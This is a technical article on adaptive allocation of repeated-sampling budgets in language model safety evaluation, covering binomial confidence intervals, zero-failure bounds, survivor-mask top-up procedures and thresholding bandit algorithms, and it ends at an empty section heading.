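# Adaptive allocation of generation budgets in language model evaluation

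## Per-prompt risk and the limits of equal sampling

A language model samples its reply randomly, one token at a time, so two runs on the same prompt can end differently. A model may refuse a harmful request nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. An evaluator who runs each prompt once sees only one of the possible replies. Repeating the prompt gives an estimate of how often the model fails on it, but each run takes time and money, and the evaluator has a limited number to divide among hundreds or thousands of prompts. Evaluators commonly give every prompt the same number of runs. Adaptive allocation instead gives more runs to prompts whose failure rate is still uncertain and fewer to those where a handful of runs has already given a clear enough estimate.

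In one test prompt, a user says he manages his grandmother's money and asks for a phone script that will get her to read out her banking password. One run of the model on this prompt is a *trajectory*. Here it is a single reply, but for an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, it may be a long sequence of actions. A *judge*, which can be a program, another model or a person, labels the trajectory a failure if the reply supplies the script. The *per-prompt risk*, p, is the probability that the judge labels a new trajectory on this prompt a failure. The evaluator chooses a *threshold*, τ, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. The examples below use τ = 10% to keep the arithmetic easy, though it would be far too lax for a grave harm. The *generation budget* is the total number of trajectories the evaluator can generate across all prompts, and *uniform allocation*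 gives every prompt the same number.

### The binomial model

The usual statistical model treats trajectories on one prompt as flips of a biased coin. Each fails with probability p, whatever happened on the others, and the number of failures k in n trajectories then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the n trajectories fail. The observed rate k/n equals p on average at any n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a risk of 10% and 20 trajectories, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and the evaluator must run 80 trajectories to halve it. With 20 trajectories from the same prompt, the evaluator will see no failures about 12% of the time and four or more about 13% of the time.

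Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, assumes independent replies as a practical approximation but warns that shared serving conditions can correlate them, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small. The model version, system prompt, sampling settings and judge must also stay fixed, because p depends on all of them as well as on the prompt's wording.

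### Average, count and worst case

What does the evaluator want to know about a benchmark of M prompts? Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, work with three summaries of the per-prompt probabilities. In terms of risk, these are the average of all the p values, the number of prompts with p above τ, and the largest p in the set. (Kher and colleagues count passes rather than failures, so their worst case is the lowest pass rate.)

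Two invented benchmarks of five prompts show how far the summaries can part company:

| Benchmark | Risks of the five prompts | Average risk | Prompts above 10% | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 6% | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| B | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 26% | 6% | 1 | 26% |

An operator whose users send these prompts in equal numbers can expect the same number of incidents from either set. But a hostile user who finds the worst prompt in B and tries it ten times has a 95% chance of at least one failure, compared with 46% in A. Counting the prompts above the threshold can also rank sets differently than comparing their worst prompts. Risks of 14%, 13%, 1%, 1% and 1% again average 6%, but this set has more prompts above the threshold than B and a less risky worst prompt.

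The summaries also require different amounts of sampling per prompt. With three trajectories on each of 100 prompts and an average risk of 6%, the standard error of the estimated average is at most 1.4 percentage points, so sampling every prompt equally and only a few times is reasonable for that purpose. But three trajectories reveal very little about any one prompt, and the count above τ depends on correctly classifying each prompt's risk as above or below τ.

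### Confidence intervals and coverage

To place a prompt, the evaluator needs a range of plausible risks as well as the estimate k/n. A 95% confidence interval is such a range, computed from k and n. The *coverage* of the method used to compute it is how often, over repeated evaluations, the interval contains the true p. A sound 95% method has coverage of about 95% or more. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that p lies in the particular interval an evaluator has computed.

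The textbook method, the Wald interval, is k/n plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It is unreliable at low risks, where safety evaluators mostly work. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the point 0%. A prompt with a 1% risk produces no failures in 20 trajectories 82% of the time, so the Wald interval excludes the true risk in at least 82% of such evaluations.

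More data does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at p = 0.5% the coverage of the 95% Wald interval rises to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop occurs because failure counts are whole numbers. When an evaluation has exactly one failure, the upper end of its interval is just above 0.5% at 591 trajectories and just below it at 592, so the intervals from the 15% of evaluations with exactly one failure no longer contain the true rate.

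The exact interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial formula. Its lower limit is the risk at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the risk at which k or fewer failures would have that probability. With no failures the lower limit is 0%, and when every sample fails the upper limit is 100%. The interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every p, but it is often wider than necessary.

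The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses it more carefully. For each candidate p it asks whether k/n lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the candidate instead of from the estimate. Solving for the candidates that pass gives, with z = 1.96:

(k + z²/2 ± z · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 20 trajectories, the three recipes give these 95% intervals:

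| Failures in 20 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 10 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 27.2% to 72.8% |

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian. They also consider Clopper-Pearson but don't recommend it. They prioritize coverage close to 95% and short intervals, and a safety evaluator's priorities are slightly different. Wilson coverage can fall well below 95% at very low risks. With 20 trajectories and a true risk just under 0.9%, a single failure puts the whole interval above the true risk, and coverage falls to about 84%. This error is harmless if τ is 10%, because the interval still starts far below the threshold, but it matters if τ is near 1%. An evaluator who has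 to guarantee an error rate should prefer Clopper-Pearson.

### The zero-failure bound

On most prompts in a safety benchmark a well-trained model will produce no failures in a small sample. This case has a simple formula. If the true risk is p, the probability of n clean trajectories in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit, call it u, is the risk at which a clean record that long would have a probability of only 5%:

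(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty clean trajectories therefore give a limit of 13.9%, which is too high to clear a prompt at τ = 10%. Twenty-eight give 10.1%, so the evaluator needs 29, which give 9.8%. Benchmarks commonly sample each prompt only a few times, and the limits are then very loose, at 63% after three clean trajectories and 45% after five. A limit below 1% requires 299 clean trajectories. For larger n, the limit is approximately 3/n.

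These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% error allowance covers the chance of underestimating the risk. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval reserves half the allowance for overestimating it, which is why the table shows 16.8% for 20 clean trajectories instead of 13.9%. With the two-sided interval, clearing a prompt at 10% takes 36 clean trajectories instead of 29. An evaluator should choose between the two before looking at the data.

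Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same limit for small clinical trials and used it to plan them. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug suffer hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective therapy and none lose hearing, investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under that therapy is below 31%. Carter and Woolson also caution against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no harm occurred in a small trial. The same caution applies to prompts.

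### Where equal shares go to waste

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 trajectories for 100 prompts and gives each prompt 100. The threshold is 10%, and the evaluator uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Three prompts in the set have true risks of 50%, 0.1% and 12%.

Ten trajectories are usually enough for the prompt with a 50% failure rate. It produces at least four failures in ten about 83% of the time, and four failures give an interval from 12.2% to 73.8%, entirely above the threshold. The other 90 trajectories narrow the estimate without changing the verdict. The prompt with a 0.1% failure rate needs 36 trajectories without a failure and has a 96% chance of producing them, so 64 of its 100 are surplus.

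The prompt at 12% is harder to classify. Its most likely result is 12 failures in 100, which gives an interval from 6.4% to 20.0%, so the evaluator still cannot tell whether its true risk is above or below 10%. The number of trajectories needed depends on the *gap*, the distance between a prompt's true risk and the threshold. Here the gap is two percentage points, so the interval must shrink to about two points on either side of the estimate. That takes roughly 1.96² · p(1 − p)/gap² trajectories, where p is the true risk, or about 1,000 for this prompt. Under equal sampling, the evaluator can add trajectories for this prompt only by adding the same number for the 99 others, most of which do not need them.

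Kher and colleagues likewise object that fixing the number of runs in advance spends computation on prompts whose outcome is already certain. The objection is strongest for agents, where one trajectory may take many steps in an external environment. The evaluator does not know each prompt's risk beforehand and has to learn from a small first round of sampling which prompts need more samples.

### What shallow testing hides

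Broadwater introduced accelerated prompt stress testing in 2026 and named it after the practice of running electronics under heat, voltage or vibration to expose faults early. The evaluator runs each prompt many times and varies a stress, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. In a calibration study on the small open model Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a conference version of the work, reports a check that every pairing of prompt and temperature had 100 samples, all unique.

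The main study tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Broadwater first followed ordinary benchmark practice by sampling three replies per prompt at temperature 0, then sampled 100 per prompt at the same temperature. With three replies per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978. With 100, they failed on 7.8% and 19.5% of replies, respectively. Broadwater also sampled 50 replies per prompt at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Most models changed little, and GPT-OSS-20B failed less often as temperature rose, so raising the temperature is not a reliable way to expose failures.

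Greater sampling depth cannot explain most of this contrast. The average of k/n is unbiased with three replies per prompt as well as with a hundred, so extra sampling makes the average less variable but does not systematically raise it. Scoring explains part of the gap. The benchmark score gives half credit to a reply that neither refuses nor causes direct harm, while the failure rate counts that reply as a full failure, and such replies made up 14.1% of Gemma's output. But a gap remains even when half credit is applied to the deep run's own labels, which gives scores of 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B. Chance variation in the shallow test is too small to explain the remaining gap, so something else presumably differed between the two runs.

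Sampling more trajectories per prompt increases the number of prompts on which the evaluator sees a failure. A prompt with a 5% risk of failure per trajectory has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three trajectories, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 100. Accordingly, Broadwater found that the share of prompts with no observed failures was lower in the deep run for all four models.

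In a later experiment, reported in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average failure rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had no failures in the first five attempts, 790 failed at least once in the separate 150. Gemma showed the same pattern at a lower level. Its average failure rate was 0.63% both times, while the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290.

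Not all of these newly exposed prompts are dangerous. A prompt with a 0.5% risk has a 53% chance of failing at least once in 150 trajectories, even though its risk is well below a 10% threshold.

The long run sampled every prompt to equal depth, which took 854,100 generations per model. For Qwen, about 621,000 of these went to the 4,140 prompts that never failed. An evaluator sorting prompts at τ = 10% could have stopped each of those after 36 clean trajectories and saved about 472,000 generations, more than half the run. At τ = 1%, it could not have stopped on any of them, because the two-sided upper limit is still 2.4% after 150 clean trajectories.

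## Initial batch, survivor mask and top-up

The evaluator first runs an *initial batch* of trajectories, with the same small number for every prompt, to find out which prompts need more sampling. Some prompts' confidence intervals will already lie wholly above or wholly below the threshold. These prompts are *resolved* and receive no more trajectories. The others are *survivors* and receive the rest of the budget. A *survivor mask* marks each prompt as true or false to record whether it is a survivor, and a *top-up* is a further batch run only on survivors. The terms "survivor mask" and "top-up" are descriptive and don't name a published method.

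### The procedure

The evaluator has M prompts and chooses an initial batch of n₀ trajectories per prompt.

1. Run n₀ trajectories on every prompt. For each prompt, record the number of trajectories n and the number of failures k.
2. Compute each survivor's confidence interval from its k and n. (At the start, every prompt is a survivor.)
3. If the upper limit is below τ, record the verdict "below". If the lower limit is above τ, record "above".
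4. Set the mask to false for every prompt with a verdict and leave it true for the rest.
5. If the mask has no true values left, or the budget is spent, stop and record "unresolved" for any remaining survivors.
6. Otherwise, divide the next batch equally among the survivors and run it.
7. Add the new trajectories and failures to each survivor's earlier n and k, and return to step 2.

Suppose five prompts have 0, 1, 5, 7 and 16 failures in 32 trajectories, with τ at 10%. Using the one-sided 95% limits of the example below, the mask is false, true, true, false, false. The evaluator has *cleared* the first prompt (verdict "below") and *flagged* the last two (verdict "above"), but the mask is false for all three, so the verdicts need a separate list.

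### A benchmark of 1,000 prompts

For example, an evaluator might have 1,000 prompts, a budget of 100,000 trajectories and a threshold of 10%. Unknown to the evaluator, 900 prompts have a risk of 0.1%, 60 have a risk of 8% and 40 have a risk of 50%. Uniform allocation would give each prompt 100 trajectories. The adaptive evaluator starts with 32 per prompt and computes exact one-sided 95% upper and lower confidence limits on each prompt's risk, with no correction for checking the data more than once.

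Zero failures in 32 give an upper limit of 8.9%, which clears the prompt. A single failure raises that limit to 14.0%, so the prompt survives. At the other end, six failures give a lower limit of 8.5% and seven give 10.7%, so it takes seven to flag a prompt. The binomial formula then gives the average result of the first check:

| True risk | Prompts | Cleared | Flagged | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
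| 0.1% | 900 | 871.6 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| 8% | 60 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 55.1 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

The initial batch uses 32,000 trajectories and leaves about 84 survivors. Dividing the remaining 68,000 trajectories among them gives each survivor about 810 more, whereas uniform allocation would give each 100 in total.

If the evaluator uses all 68,000 trajectories in a single top-up, each survivor ends with about 841. The evaluator then clears prompts with 69 or fewer failures and flags those with 100 or more. All the surviving prompts with a 0.1% failure rate clear, as do about 34 of the 55 with an 8% rate. The other 21 or so remain unresolved.

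That single top-up is wasteful, because a third of the survivors are prompts at 0.1% that were unlucky enough to fail once. With one failure, a prompt needs only 46 trajectories to clear. So the evaluator could first add 14 trajectories per survivor, check again, and then spend what is left. The extra round costs fewer than 1,200 trajectories and cuts the survivors to about 52, each of which can then receive about 1,280 more. The three plans compare as follows, on average:

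| Plan, with 100,000 trajectories | Correctly cleared | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for every prompt | 905 | 40 | 0.3 | 54 |
| 32 for every prompt, then one top-up | 938 | 40 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 32 for every prompt, then two top-ups | 949 | 40 | 1.0 | 10 |

The adaptive plans resolve many more prompts and make slightly more mistakes. All the mistakes in the table involve prompts at 8% that failed unusually often early on. Under the adaptive plans, the evaluator stops sampling such a prompt as soon as it is flagged, so later trajectories can't correct the verdict. Each extra check is also another opportunity to flag a prompt by chance, so uncorrected 95% limits don't guarantee a 5% error rate when the evaluator checks repeatedly.

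The example has no wrongly cleared prompts largely because of the risks assigned to its prompts. A prompt with a 50% risk has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of producing 32 clean trajectories. But if the 60 borderline prompts had a risk of 12% instead of 8%, the evaluator would wrongly clear about one of them at the first check. At a risk of exactly 10%, a prompt has a 3.4% chance of clearing at that check. A benchmark with hundreds of prompts just above the threshold would therefore wrongly clear roughly three in every hundred of them.

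### Choosing the settings

The size of the initial batch matters most because every prompt receives it. The batch should be large enough to clear a prompt with no failures. At a 10% threshold, this takes the 29 trajectories from the previous section, or 36 with a two-sided interval. Starting at 46 would also clear prompts with one failure immediately, but it would use 46,000 trajectories in the example. Starting at 32 and topping up only the survivors to 46 uses about 33,200 and gives nearly the same verdicts.

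With a very small initial batch, the first check can flag prompts but cannot clear them. Eight trajectories without a failure give an upper limit of 31.2%, which is too high to clear a prompt, while three failures in eight give a lower limit of 11.1%, which is high enough to flag one. In the example, a check at n₀ = 8 flags about 34 of the 40 prompts with a 50% failure rate and wrongly flags 1.3 of the 60 with an 8% rate, almost twice as many as a check at n₀ = 32. More than 960 prompts survive. Flagging this early saves 24 trajectories on each of about 35 prompts, or less than 1% of the budget, which is too little to justify the added errors unless individual trajectories are very expensive.

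*The Instability of Safety* (2025) studies how refusals change with random seed and temperature. It recommends at least three samples per prompt because it found that a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and three reach 95% agreement. This advice is meant for getting a stable label and doesn't cover clearing a prompt at a threshold.

At a 1% threshold, where clearing a prompt takes 299 clean trajectories, the initial batch would require 299,000 trajectories for the 1,000 prompts. With only 100,000, the evaluator can flag risky prompts early but can't set safe ones aside using few trajectories, so the procedure loses most of its advantage.

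The evaluator also has to decide which resolved prompts to set aside. Dropping both cleared and flagged prompts frees the most budget, and in the example it allows a top-up of about 810 trajectories for each remaining prompt. An evaluator who wants to know how bad the flagged prompts are, or to collect more of their failures for developers to study, can keep sampling them. Keeping them leaves about 124 prompts after the first check and reduces the top-up to about 550 trajectories each. Setting aside only the flagged prompts would free very little budget because the 900 safest prompts would all stay in, and the top-up would fall to about 71 trajectories each.

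Top-up batches can stay the same size or grow. Small equal batches release resolved prompts promptly but require many checks. Taking a survivor from 32 trajectories to 1,024 in steps of 32 involves 31 further checks, while doubling the total each time involves five. Growing batches suit the problem because easy prompts leave early and the rest need large increases in n before their intervals narrow noticeably. Early checks are most useful at trajectory counts where a verdict can change. With one-sided 95% limits, prompts with zero, one and two failures first clear a 10% threshold at 29, 46 and 61 trajectories.

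A cap per prompt limits how many trajectories the evaluator uses on prompts that are hard or impossible to resolve. A prompt whose true risk is exactly at the 10% threshold has no correct verdict, and its share of each batch grows as other survivors drop out. With a cap of 1,000 trajectories, prompts within about 1.6 percentage points of the threshold are more likely than not to end unresolved. An evaluator who doesn't care about differences that small can use this cap and put the leftover budget toward more prompts.

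Survivors need not receive equal shares either. After a shallow first batch, thousands of prompts may have no failures, so the evaluator needs other information to choose among them. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first five replies per prompt to predict failures from the prompt's wording and its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then ranked the prompts with no early failures by predicted risk. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth failed at least once in the separate run of 150, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

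A much simpler ranking, by similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen, finding failures at 2.40 times the base rate, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. A single failure in 150 doesn't put a prompt above the threshold, though, and Broadwater and Broadwater treat the scores only as a way to set priorities. An evaluator can use such a ranking to decide which survivors to sample first, but should still judge each prompt by its own counts.

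### Three verdicts

At the end, the evaluator classifies each prompt as above the threshold, below it or unresolved, and should report the number of prompts in each group. In the example with one top-up, an unresolved prompt has between 70 and 99 failures in 841 trajectories, an observed rate of 8.3% to 11.8%. These prompts all have a true risk of 8%, but the evaluator doesn't know that. A prompt with a true risk of 11% would fall in the same range about three times in four.

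Counting unresolved prompts as safe would also reward an evaluator for stopping early. If the evaluator stopped after eight trajectories per prompt, about 965 of the 1,000 prompts in the example would be unresolved and so count as safe, including about six that fail half the time.

It is better to report the number of prompts above the threshold as a range. With about 41 flagged and 21 unresolved, the range is about 41 to 62, though the true number could fall outside it because some of the verdicts already given may be wrong. An organisation deciding whether to release a model can treat unresolved prompts as failures, generate more trajectories for them or send them to a human reviewer. It should choose one of these options before seeing the results.

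*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the same three-way verdict to regression testing of AI agents, which checks whether an agent has got worse after a change. Its threshold is a minimum success rate, so the directions are reversed. An agent passes a scenario if the confidence interval for its success rate lies above the threshold, fails if the interval lies below it, and otherwise receives "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj treats as a sign that more evidence is needed. The framework uses Wilson intervals by default and Clopper-Pearson intervals where a formal guarantee is needed.

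Stopping early matters for agents because their runs are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that a single regression check with 50 scenarios and 100 runs of each, at $5 to $15 per run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Stopping at a threshold or at a width

Most published protocols for repeated sampling stop when an estimate is precise enough, regardless of where the threshold lies. Broadwater suggests stopping once a prompt's estimated failure rate is stable to within a desired tolerance, and reports diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50 samples. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian alternative to common success metrics, recommends adding samples until the intervals narrow to widths chosen in advance.

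The most developed code of this kind is optstop, an open-source Python package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), optstop stops sampling a test item, or a whole group of items, once the interval for its score is narrower than a set width. It can also stop when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the set width, which delays stopping and gives rare successes more chances to appear.

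A width rule allocates the budget very differently from a threshold rule. Pilditch's tests used 97% intervals and a target width of five percentage points. For one prompt with a risk of 50%, reaching that width takes about 1,880 trajectories under the normal approximation, although 32 are nearly always enough to flag the prompt at a 10% threshold. At a risk of 8%, the interval reaches the target width after about 550 trajectories. It then runs from roughly 5.5% to 10.5%, which still includes the threshold, so the evaluator would stop with the prompt unresolved.

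The width rule is the right choice for optstop, whose purpose is to estimate a score. Pilditch tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. Stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the overall score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These savings concern the precision of a group's score, so an evaluator can't infer from them how many individual prompts would receive the correct verdict at a threshold.

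An evaluator could build the threshold version in Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework. AISI's *Early Stopping* documents one function that Inspect calls before each run, which can skip the run, and another that receives the score afterwards. The second function would update k, n and the mask, and the first would skip runs for any prompt whose mask value is false. Inspect's setting for the number of runs per prompt would be the cap. Inspect doesn't reassign skipped runs to other prompts, so the cap must be high enough for the survivors (about 841 in the example), and the evaluator's code must track how much of the total budget has been used. Inspect logs every skipped run, so the evaluator can audit the allocation later.

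### Elimination against rivals

The threshold procedure compares each prompt with a fixed number. In an older and larger body of work, called best-arm identification, the evaluator wants the best of several options and drops those that fall too far behind the leader. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine whose arms pay out at different unknown rates. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (Mason, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists finding the best arm and finding every arm above a threshold as separate problems. The bookkeeping looks much the same in both, but the budget goes to different places.

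Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard algorithm, successive elimination. In each round t, the experimenter samples every surviving arm once and updates its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. With K arms and an allowed error probability δ, the experimenter drops an arm if its average trails the current leader's by at least 2α, where

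α = √(ln(c · K · t²/δ) / t)

and c is a constant above 4. The experimenter stops when one arm is left, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is the best one.

The K and t² inside the logarithm widen the margin to allow for many arms and repeated checks. The uncorrected limits in the 1,000-prompt example do not allow for either, so they are much narrower. With 1,000 arms, δ at 5% and c just above 4, the required lead exceeds 1 until round 81, so before then the experimenter cannot drop an arm that always fails even if another always succeeds.

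If the evaluator treated prompts as arms and failures as rewards, successive elimination would search for the single riskiest prompt. That would answer the worst-case question from the previous section, but it would work badly on the example because the 40 prompts at 50% are tied, and the search would normally keep sampling them indefinitely. Under the threshold rule, the evaluator flags nearly all of them after the initial batch. The rule drops prompts at both extremes and concentrates samples on those near τ, whereas successive elimination concentrates them on the prompts with the highest failure rates.

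*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) describes *successive rejects*, a method that starts from a fixed budget instead of a fixed error probability. The experimenter divides the budget into K − 1 phases, samples the surviving arms equally in each, and drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of every phase, even if the difference is small enough to be chance. With four arms and 100 samples, the first arm dropped gets 16 samples, the second gets 21, and the last two get 31 each. The bound on the probability of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially as the budget grows, but its value depends on differences between the arms that the experimenter doesn't know in advance.

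Audibert and colleagues contrast this with racing algorithms, which fix the confidence level and use as few samples as possible to reach it. The survivor-mask procedure fixes both the confidence level for each check and the total budget. Some prompts may therefore not get a verdict, so the procedure needs "unresolved" as an outcome.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced *successive halving*, which removes half of the options in each round and takes more samples from each of the rest. This too would fit the 1,000 prompts poorly. If the evaluator ranked them by failure rate after the initial batch and kept the riskiest half, 500 prompts would go forward when only about 84 needed more sampling. Those 500 would include the 40 clearest failures.

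Rival elimination suits choosing among models, since a developer usually wants to deploy only one. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) adapts successive rejects to this choice. Its algorithm, Synchronized Successive Rejects, gives all the surviving models the same questions and compares them question by question. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing their results removes much of the noise in the difference between their scores.

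If two models have accuracies of 80% and 75% and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores on one question has a variance of 0.35. If the stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, the variance falls to 0.05, and the developer needs about one-seventh as many questions for the same precision. Across 15 benchmarks, the method had a lower average error rate than every baseline that Lyu and colleagues tried. According to the lay summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, the cost of finding the best model could fall by a factor of three. Pairing doesn't help in this way when a model is compared with a threshold, because τ is a fixed number with no noise to cancel.

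*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies elimination to candidate algorithms that a language model writes for optimization problems, such as packing items into bins. Standard practice is to score every candidate on the full set of problem instances. AdaEva instead scores the survivors on a few more instances at a time, adds the results to those already stored, and drops weak candidates until the next generation has the required size. One version follows successive halving. The other is a race that starts statistical tests after five instances, adds one instance per round, and drops a candidate only when a test finds it inferior at the 5% level.

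Nguyen and colleagues compared both versions against evaluation on fixed numbers of instances in 14 combinations of search framework, benchmark and language model, giving each method the same evaluation budget. The race had the best average rank on unseen problems in eight combinations, and at least one of the two versions ranked in the top two in 13. The adaptive versions examined 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as full evaluation did.

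The race also adjusted the number of instances per candidate to the benchmark. In bin packing, an initial set of candidates ranked in the same order on every instance, and the race used an average of 7 instances per candidate. On a set of continuous mathematical functions, where the rankings varied more between instances, it used an average of 23. In one framework, however, some settings with a small, fixed number of instances beat both adaptive versions on bin packing, where a single instance was already enough to rank the candidates.

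By default, the race can also bring eliminated candidates back to fill the next generation. When Nguyen and colleagues turned this off, results worsened by about 19% on the continuous functions but barely changed on the other benchmarks they checked. The survivor-mask procedure never resumes sampling a resolved prompt, so a prompt with an 8% risk that fails seven times in its first 32 trajectories stays flagged. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens by spending a small part of the budget on fresh trajectories for a random sample of resolved prompts.

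## How many trajectories a prompt needs

In the 1,000-prompt example, 32 trajectories were enough to flag nearly every prompt at 50%, where the gap is 40 percentage points. Even 841 trajectories were too few for many of the prompts at 8%, where the gap is two points.

### The price of a small gap

The number of trajectories a prompt needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, as in the first section's formula, because halving the width of an interval takes four times as many trajectories. A prompt with a tenth of the gap therefore needs about a hundred times as many. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) proves a version of this for a set of options with normally distributed results. If every average is x times as far from the threshold, the number of samples needed falls by a factor of x².

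For failure counts the inverse square is only approximate, because the noise also depends on the risk. A sharper rule is

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / kl(p, τ)

where δ is the permitted error probability and kl is the relative entropy between two biased coins, also called the Bernoulli relative entropy:

kl(p, τ) = p · ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

The relative entropy is the average amount of evidence that one trajectory provides against the risk being τ when it is p. If a prompt's risk is 8% and the threshold is 10%, a failure is 0.8 times as likely at 8% as at 10%, so each failure is slight evidence for 10%. A clean trajectory is 1.022 times as likely at 8%, which is even weaker evidence for 8%, but clean trajectories are far more common. Weighting the natural logarithms of the two ratios by how often each outcome occurs gives a relative entropy of 0.00237 per trajectory. With δ = 0.05, the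 evaluator wants the whole record to be 20 times as likely at 8% as at 10%. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so this takes about 1,260 trajectories.

At a 10% threshold and δ = 0.05, the rule gives these numbers:

| True risk | Gap (percentage points) | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 30 |
| 5% | 5 | 180 |
| 8% | 2 | 1,260 |
| 9% | 1 | 5,230 |
| 12% | 2 | 1,420 |
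| 20% | 10 | 67 |
| 50% | 40 | 6 |

When the risk is 0%, the rule reduces to the zero-failure bound, so it again gives 29 trajectories. A prompt with a risk of 20% is just as far from the threshold as one at 0%, but it needs more than twice as many trajectories because its results vary more.

The 1,420 trajectories for a prompt at 12% are more than the first section's estimate of about 1,000. With 1,000 trajectories, the two-sided interval excludes the threshold only if the observed rate is at least as high as the true risk, which happens about half the time. With 1,420, the interval excludes the threshold about two-thirds of the time.

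Lowering the error probability δ requires far fewer additional trajectories than resolving a smaller gap. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the requirement at 8% from 1,260 trajectories to about 2,240, whereas halving the gap raises it to 5,230. *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (2017) finds the same logarithmic growth in 1/δ for the related task of picking the one dose closest to a target.

The evaluator doesn't know p, so the rule is useful for planning a budget but can't serve as a stopping rule.

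### The thresholding bandit problem

Machine-learning researchers study this task as the *thresholding bandit problem*, in which the prompts are the arms and the aim is to sort them into those above and below the threshold. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares finding the best arms to a contest and thresholding to an exam.

The problem has two versions. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the evaluator chooses an error probability and samples until the verdicts meet it. In the *fixed-budget* version, the evaluator has T trajectories and tries to make the fewest errors with them. Locatelli and colleagues warn that results for one version do not generally carry over to the other. When a prompt is unexpectedly hard, an evaluator working to a fixed confidence can sample for longer, but one with a fixed budget has to take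 the extra trajectories from other prompts, without knowing in advance how hard any of them are.

For fixed confidence, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2022), in *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification*, give a general lower limit on the average number of samples. Applied to sorting prompts, it becomes

average total ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ 1/kl(p, τ)

The sum runs over all the prompts, and δ is now the probability of at least one wrong verdict in the whole set. *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration* (2023) defines the evidence on each arm, here a prompt, as its share of the samples times its relative entropy. Making each prompt's share proportional to 1/kl therefore maximizes the weakest evidence.

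In the 1,000-prompt example with δ at 5%, the lower limit is about 73,000 trajectories, and the 60 prompts at 8% account for 74% of them. Uniform allocation raises the limit to about 895,000, because every prompt must get as many trajectories as the hardest ones. These limits are accurate only when δ is very small, and real methods need more trajectories, but the twelvefold ratio is a fair measure of how much uneven sampling helps on this benchmark.

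### H and the APT rule

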